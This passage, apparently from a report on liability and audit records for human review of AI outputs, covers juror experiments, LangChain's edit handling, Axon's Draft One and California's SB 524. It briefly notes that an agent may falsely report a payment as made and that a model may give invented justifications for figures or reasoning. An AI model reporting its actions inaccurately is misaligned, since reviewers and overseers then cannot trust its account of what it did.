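For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other kind of treatment. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about 700 people, nearly all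 for failing comprehension checks, and report that including them would not have changed the results.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts have no juries in such cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

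| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

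All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was unusual, the 2023 participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally, while the 2020 participants rated accepting it as slightly more reasonable. Rejecting unusual advice therefore didn't protect the doctor, even though it meant giving the standard treatment.

A doctor who rejects an AI's standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In the 2020 sample, the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference for the unusual dose was also 1.22 points. In the 2023 US sample, both differences were 0.42, so going against the AI still lowered the doctor's score, but only about a third as much. The drop may reflect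 a change in attitudes, or just differences in how the two studies recruited and screened people.

These results are mildly encouraging for the clerk. Jurors don't seem to regard following a machine's advice as careless in itself, at least when the employer has adopted the machine for routine use. But competent doctors may disagree about a chemotherapy dose, while an account number is either the supplier's or not. Participants also judged only one story, about cancer treatment, and didn't hear the opposing experts who would testify at a real trial.

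Neither experiment includes a doctor who modifies the advice. If the AI recommended 4,500 mg and the doctor prescribed 2,000 mg, jurors might see a doctor who sensibly moved towards normal practice, or one who followed neither the AI nor the guidelines. The published ratings don't show which view jurors would take, because participants saw only doctors who completely accepted or completely rejected the advice.

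### Radiologists who overrule the machine

Jurors can be much harsher on a person who misses something an AI system caught. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which members of the public decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI software, reports the figures in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. Of 1,334 participants, some read that an AI system had flagged the abnormality and others that it had missed it too. When the AI had found the brain bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when it had not. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

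When the researchers told participants how often the AI system was wrong, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%. A clerk who ignored a fraud warning would similarly want a jury to know if most of the agent's warnings were false alarms. Her employer or the developer would need to have measured how often that happened.

It also matters whether the reviewer examines the case before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 participants. In each version of the story, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing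 the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to about 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI.

The diagnosis and the injury were the same in both versions, so the participants must have been responding to how the radiologist worked. They may have taken the earlier reading as proof of independent judgement. A payments clerk could produce similar evidence by entering the sum and the account number from the invoice before seeing the agent's proposal. This might also catch the fraud, provided the invoice was genuine. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy, and a procedure that only makes a reviewer look more careful would not help the person harmed. About half of the participants still found against the radiologist when the radiologist had done two readings.

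### What jurors might make of an edit

The radiologist experiments suggest that jurors may treat the part a reviewer changed differently from the part she kept, though these experiments don't include an edit either. Suppose a supplier has moved to a new bank, the agent proposes the new account number, and the clerk changes it back to the old one. She has overruled a machine that was right, like the radiologist who dismissed a correct warning. If the agent instead proposes a fraudster's account number and she keeps it, she and the agent have made the same mistake, and jurors were more forgiving of radiologists who made the same mistake as the AI.

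If jurors do reason this way, their instincts are closer to dividing responsibility by contribution than to Rule 11, which holds lawyers responsible for false citations they merely left in place. The comparison is loose, though, because the AI in the radiology cases missed a problem, whereas the payment agent introduced one.

An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Participants would read about the same loss of 44,000 euros to the same fraudster, and the researchers would vary whether the clerk had approved a payment with the right sum, approved one with the wrong sum, or corrected the wrong sum before releasing it. They could also vary whether the screen showed the supplier's real account number. Jurors might blame the clerk more for missing the wrong account number if she had corrected the sum, because the correction proves she was paying attention, or less, because it shows she was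 trying to do her job. Wilner's reaction to the corrected brief suggests they would blame her more, but he was judging lawyers he had personally warned.

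## Which records show who contributed what

The lawyers' earlier drafts and emails still existed, so Judge Wang could test their claim that they had filed the wrong draft. An edited tool call may leave no such record. In some software, the reviewer's correction replaces the agent's original figure in the conversation history, so anyone who reads only that history would think the agent got the figure right.

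### How an edit can overwrite the proposal

When the clerk corrects the sum, her screen sends back a complete replacement for the waiting call. A January 2026 version of LangChain's JavaScript code then takes three steps:

1. It builds a new call from the values she sent, including the sum of 44,000 euros.
2. It gives the new call the old call's identifier, which later lets the software match the payment tool's result to it.
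3. It puts the new call into the model's own message in place of the original, and returns the message to the conversation history.

The history now contains a message in which the agent proposes to pay 44,000 euros, and nothing in the call shows that a person chose the figure. The code doesn't read the reviewer's name either. It leaves the rest of the message unchanged, so if the model had also written there that it would pay 48,000 euros, the mismatch would be a clue that the call was edited.

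An investigator with only this history would see a clerk who approved a payment with the right sum and the wrong account number. They wouldn't see that she had corrected the sum. That correction counts in her favour, but it also counts against her, because finding one error gave her reason to check the rest of the proposal. If she had typed 440,000 by accident, the mistake would look like the agent's. Asking the agent wouldn't help, because the model would generate its answer from the altered history and might well justify a figure it never proposed.

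The same code can lose an edit altogether. Suppose the agent proposes two payments in one message, and the clerk corrects the first and rejects the second. The code keeps only the rejected call in the message and returns to the model without making either payment. The current history then contains neither the first proposal nor her correction.

The original normally survives elsewhere, though. The state that the software saves at the pause still contains the call for 48,000 euros. LangGraph, the library that saves it, lets programmers retrieve a conversation's earlier states, so an investigator can compare the versions before and after the edit. The request sent to the clerk's screen also contains the original arguments, and her employer can log it. But someone has to plan to keep these records, because a store that exists only in the computer's memory is lost when the program stops, and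 a company may delete old states to save space.

Newer versions add a notice to the result of an edited call that marks the executed values as a reviewer's. But the deployer can remove this notice, so the saved state is still the better evidence of what the agent first proposed.

### Police reports without a first draft

The loss of original drafts has become a legal question in American policing. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, write that hundreds of US police departments use it. They add that the police report is often the main account of what happened, because nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas.

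In a July 2025 investigation of Draft One, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The draft was gone once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window. The logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed.

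Some departments couldn't list the reports they had written with the tool. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports.

EFF later gave the example of an officer whose testimony contradicts the report. The officer could say "the AI wrote that", and it would be hard to prove otherwise. An honest officer who had overlooked the software's mistake would find it just as hard to prove that the software made it.

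An Axon product manager said that the company didn't store original drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, whose users don't have to keep every version of a report. In a statement to Ars Technica, reported in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that police had long saved only the final, approved report and that officers remained fully responsible for its content.

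The word-processor comparison is weak. As EFF replied, a report that an officer types has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. When officers delete their own sentences from a typed report, it is still clear who wrote the rest. The argument that whoever signs a report is responsible for all of it is more consistent. But even if the officer must answer for every word, a court deciding whether the officer lied needs to know who wrote which words, and so does a department deciding whether the software tends to invent threats.

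Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated the month before EFF's investigation, describes a project in which a language model compares drafts with the reports officers submit, so that the company can learn what officers correct. After removing personal details, Axon could keep summaries of the edits for up to seven years.

### What California's law preserves

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police departments to have a policy that every report written fully or partly with AI must include a statement that AI was used and the name of the program. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct".

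The department must also keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The audit trail must show who used AI to create the report and which footage they used.

The officer's signature makes the officer answerable for the whole report. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a briefing for police leaders, says that the signature "preserves officer responsibility". Keeping the first draft as evidence of who contributed what is compatible with that responsibility.

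The law requires fewer records than the bill's sponsors first wanted. As introduced, the bill would have required departments to keep every draft, according to LegiPlex. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) reports that the Assembly's amendments also narrowed the audit trail. The enacted text doesn't require a record of who edited the draft, when, or why. If a sergeant revises a report after the officer has, comparing the first and final versions shows the changes but not who made them. When the law was signed, the head of the public defenders' association that had sponsored it said in a California Senate press release that everyone in the legal system deserves "to know who wrote the police report," which the law only partly ensures.

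The records also omit some of what an officer contributes before the first draft exists. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that officers can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the draft. The log shows whether an officer did so, but the software doesn't store the words. A false statement in a draft "produced solely" by AI could therefore have come from the officer.

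EFF had warned that the bill would make Draft One, as it then worked, unlawful in California. Axon changed the product, announcing an option to retain original drafts from December 2025. The option is off by default and saves only the unedited version. A department can also set the software to delete drafts along with the footage. Axon advises against this where reports must be kept longer than the footage, because deleting a draft before its report would break California's rule.

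Police and prosecutors are still deciding how to handle AI-drafted reports. San Diego's police banned them in March 2026, partly because of SB 524, according to the law firm Vista Criminal Law. But in July the department asked for information about programs that help officers write reports, and by October it was considering using them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). Utah requires a disclosure and a certificate of accuracy, while prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept AI-assisted narratives. In November 2026, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police about disclosing AI use (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

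Fradella and White describe a recent Australian test in which Draft One wrote that somebody with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. An officer checked the body-camera footage and found that the woman had said there were no threats. If the sentence had reached a signed report, the footage alone could have shown that it was false, but only the first draft could have shown that the software had introduced the error and the officer had left it in.

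### Rules and formats for recording changes

Makers of drugs and medical devices have worked under a stricter rule since 1997. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records required by the Food and Drug Administration. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of any entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Under the rule, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. A signature must include the signer's name, the time of signing and the signature's meaning, such as review, approval or authorship.

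Under such a rule, a reviewer could replace 48,000 with 44,000 in the agent's own message only if the trail kept the old figure. The requirement to state what a signature means would also help, because it would distinguish "I wrote this" from "I approved this". But Part 11 protects records, and a company could argue, much as Axon did about drafts, that an agent's proposal isn't a record until somebody releases it. Part 11 also doesn't itself require a reason for each change, although the agency's separate rules for laboratory studies do.

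The EU AI Act's logging duties are broader but less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't expressly require logs to separate an AI system's proposal from a person's edit, although logs for remote biometric identification systems must record who verified a match. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so logs could be deleted before an annual audit uncovers a fraud. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and probably wouldn't cover an invoice agent even then.

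PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a format for describing where data came from. Its three basic elements are entities (such as a document or a payment request), activities (such as a review) and agents (which can be people, organisations or software). One entity can be a "revision" of another, which implies that it keeps substantial content from the original. An "attribution" links an entity to an agent.

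In PROV, the clerk's final payment would be a revision of the agent's proposal. Attributing the whole payment to her would hide where the account number came from, so the company would have to treat each field as a separate entity and attribute the sum to her and the account number to the software. PROV allows this but doesn't require it. PROV also defines an agent as something that bears "some form of responsibility", which is an awkward fit for the software because it can be a cause but can't be liable or blameworthy. A "delegation" link partly solves this, since it can show that the software acted on the company's behalf and that the company keeps some responsibility.

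Programmers have the most practice at recording who wrote which part of a shared piece of work. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, saves work in batches called commits and can show which commit last changed each line. If a programmer commits an AI system's draft first and her corrections second, anyone can see which lines she changed. If she commits only the final version, or later merges the two commits into one, the record no longer separates her work from the AI's. Git also attributes changes by line, so someone who corrects one digit appears as the last author of the whole line. If the sum and the account number were on one line, the clerk who corrected only one of them would appear to have written both.

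Many programmers add a line to a commit's description naming the AI system as a co-author. This shows that the system took part, but not which lines it wrote. Agent Trace, a draft standard that the coding company Cursor published in January 2026, labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Human-edited AI output falls under "mixed", so the label is least informative where a reviewer has edited the code.

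The Linux project has a more useful approach, which records contribution and accountability on separate lines, neither of which can replace the other. Under its guidelines, contributors should name an AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line, but only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line. By adding it, that person certifies the right to submit the code and takes responsibility for reviewing it.

| Rule or format | Keeps the original? | Names who made each change? | Requires a reason? |
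|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 524 | Yes, the first AI draft | No, only who used AI | No |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, once it is a record | The signer, and in practice each user | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Not expressly | Only people verifying certain biometric matches | No |
| PROV | If somebody records it | If somebody records it | No |
| Git | If the draft has its own commit | Whoever made the commit | No, but there is room for one |

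### A minimum record for the payment

Keeping the original is necessary in the payment example, but an investigator applying the control view also has to know what the clerk could see and do. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, comes fairly close to what they would need. It recommends logging the reviewer's identity and rationale, the times of the request and the response, the operation under review and the decision. It also advises companies to save the agent's reasoning, the proposed action and the data behind it before notifying the reviewer. But its list doesn't include the value of each field before and after an edit.

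The table adds those values and the agent's later steps. The details are invented.

| Entry | In the payment example | Fault it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal, with the source of each value | 48,000 euros; account number taken from an email | Kept part: the wrong number came from the agent |
| What the reviewer was shown | Supplier's name and sum; account number behind a link; no warning | Kept part: whether she could have noticed the error |
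| Each change and its author | The clerk changed 48,000 to 44,000 | Changed part, such as a slip to 440,000; combination, such as a new date with an old amount |
| Reason | "Invoice total is 44,000" | Changed part and combination: whether the result matches her intention; later step: whether the lower sum was final |
| Time and options | Arrived 15:40, released 15:42; 212 payments waiting; she could approve, edit or reject | Kept part: how far she can be blamed for it |
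| Action executed | 44,000 euros left for that account, confirmed by the bank | Later step: whether the software obeyed her |
| Agent's later steps | Proposed a further 4,000 euros, which the rules sent without review | Later step: who let the second payment through |

An investigator can find a fault in the combination only by reading several entries together. In the discount case, the original proposal should show that the agent's amount depended on early payment, and the list of changes shows that the clerk altered only the date. If she gave her reason as "keep cash until Friday", she was thinking about the date and probably didn't notice that the amount depended on it. An investigator with only the final payment would see a date and a sum that were each plausible.

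The second entry has to be a copy of what the clerk saw, not a link to the supplier record. After a fraud, somebody will probably correct that record, and a link would then lead to the genuine account number. The clerk would appear to have ignored an obvious mismatch, even though the two numbers matched at the time. The company can save the values and warnings displayed, along with the version of the screen's layout, instead of a picture of every screen.

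A reviewer's access to the evidence is also easy to overlook. According to Axon, a new user role in Draft One can by default read a recording's transcript and generate a draft from it, but can't play the recording. An officer who signs a report under those settings has reviewed it against a transcript that may contain errors. Neither the first draft nor the final report would show that the officer couldn't play the recording.

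The last two entries should come from the systems that carried out the actions. An agent can generate a closing message saying it has paid the supplier even if it hasn't, so the evidence of payment should be the bank's confirmation. The record should also be kept outside the conversation that the model works from, and the clerk, her manager and the agent's software should be able to add entries but not alter them. Otherwise, the party with the most to lose from an entry may be able to change it.

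Records about the review seem to be rarer than records about the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public research papers, manuals and similar documents on AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces of what an agent did, but only six clearly showed where someone could stop the agent, two showed how to recover from a wrong action, and one showed how people could challenge such an action. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, so these figures don't show how many agents lack them, but they suggest that people who build agents have thought more about logging actions than about what a reviewer or a victim would need.

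The victim needs much less information than the investigator. A bookkeeping firm's client should get an identifier for the payment, the name of the organisation that authorised it, and somewhere to dispute it. The client doesn't need the clerk's screen layout, which the firm may not want to share. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company can hold a complete technical trace while the person affected doesn't know that an AI system acted.

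### What no log shows

Even this record wouldn't show whether the clerk read the account number. If she opened the link, the log could show that the number was on her screen for eight seconds. In that time she may have compared it with the supplier's file or answered a colleague. If she never opened the link and the number appeared nowhere else, she can't have compared it, so the company could use the log to refute a false claim that she did. But if she did check the number, she could hardly use the log to prove it.

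Signed statements don't reliably show who contributed what. Before submitting a Draft One report, officers type their name under a statement that they have "reviewed the report in detail". This makes it harder for them to deny that they had a duty to read the report, but they can sign without reading it. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the statement appears, so a report can contain a good deal of AI text without one.

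A company can design the work so that a check leaves a record. For example, the clerk could type the last four digits of the account number from the supplier's file, and the software could compare them with the proposal. There would then be a record of her input for the part of the proposal she kept as well as the part she changed. But she might copy the digits from the proposal if they were visible there, and they would match anyway if the fraudster had altered the file.

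The reason a reviewer records for an edit may not be the one she acted on. A clerk who writes "matches invoice" may be giving the reason she expects her manager to accept. A short menu of reasons saves time but encourages people to choose the first option. The agent's written reasoning is no more reliable, since a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the amount it proposed.

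The record of a payment doesn't show what the clerk's duties were. Those have to be judged from her job description, her training and what her managers tolerated in practice. Formulas for dividing responsibility, including the responsibility tensor, need these judgements as well as a log, and a very detailed log can make the resulting shares of responsibility look more certain than they are.

### What the records cost

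The record that could protect the clerk also lets her employer monitor her. The employer could use the recorded times and opened links to rank clerks by speed, and she might then open every link for a second to look diligent. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance.

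The fears are reasonable, but the employer should still record the conditions of the review and limit who can read the record and for what purpose. The entries showing 212 waiting payments and a hidden account number are the clerk's best defence, because without them the company would have only her name and a released payment. The employer could open an individual's entries after a loss or in a sampled audit, let the clerk see them too, and keep them out of routine performance scores. Recording keystrokes and webcam images would greatly increase surveillance while adding very little evidence.

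Privacy is a harder problem because the people in a draft never agreed to appear in it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) recounts testimony about an AI system that described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. Even if a doctor deletes such a sentence, a rule that preserves first drafts keeps the false claim on file. The draft is useful evidence of what the software does, but it could harm the patient if it leaked or if somebody mistook it for the record. Companies that keep drafts therefore have to mark them clearly, restrict access, and eventually delete them, which conflicts with keeping evidence for a late claim. In the payment example, the log would be worth stealing because it would contain suppliers' bank details.

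Axon's concern about disclosure is justified, since a defence lawyer can search a stored draft for anything that contradicts the final report. SB 524 reduces this risk by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't fairly present the software's first version as something the officer once said. That seems a better compromise than deleting the draft. A payments company could likewise label the original proposal as agent output that nobody had yet accepted.

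A company's legal risk also depends on what its records contain. A developer could lose a lawsuit, for example, because its logs include a fraud score that never appeared on the clerk's screen. But missing records are risky too. In cases covered by Directive 2024/2853, courts must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. A company also can't prove that a reviewer introduced an error unless it can show what its agent proposed.

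The direct cost may be modest. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports an Assembly estimate that SB 524 might cost California's roughly 600 police agencies more than $150,000 in total for new policies and compliant tools. At $150,000, the average is about $250 per agency. The estimate doesn't include the time officers and lawyers will spend reading old drafts. A payment proposal is much shorter than a police report, so storing it should cost even less, and a company can limit the fuller entries to payments that go to new accounts or exceed a set amount.

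Some attempts to prove that people reviewed a draft can damage the evidence. Draft One lets a department require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Moving words around counts as a change. An officer with an accurate draft then has to alter correct sentences, which can introduce mistakes. Another setting inserts absurd errors, such as a spy ring of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This setting doesn't require changes to correct text, but an officer can find the absurd errors by skimming and still miss a plausible one, such as a reported threat when there were no threats.

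If the clerk's employer adopted a minimum-change rule, she might alter the payment date or the reference on every correct invoice. The log would show hundreds of changes, which would make her seem attentive, and her correction of 48,000 euros to 44,000 would be hard to tell apart from the changes she made to comply with the rule.
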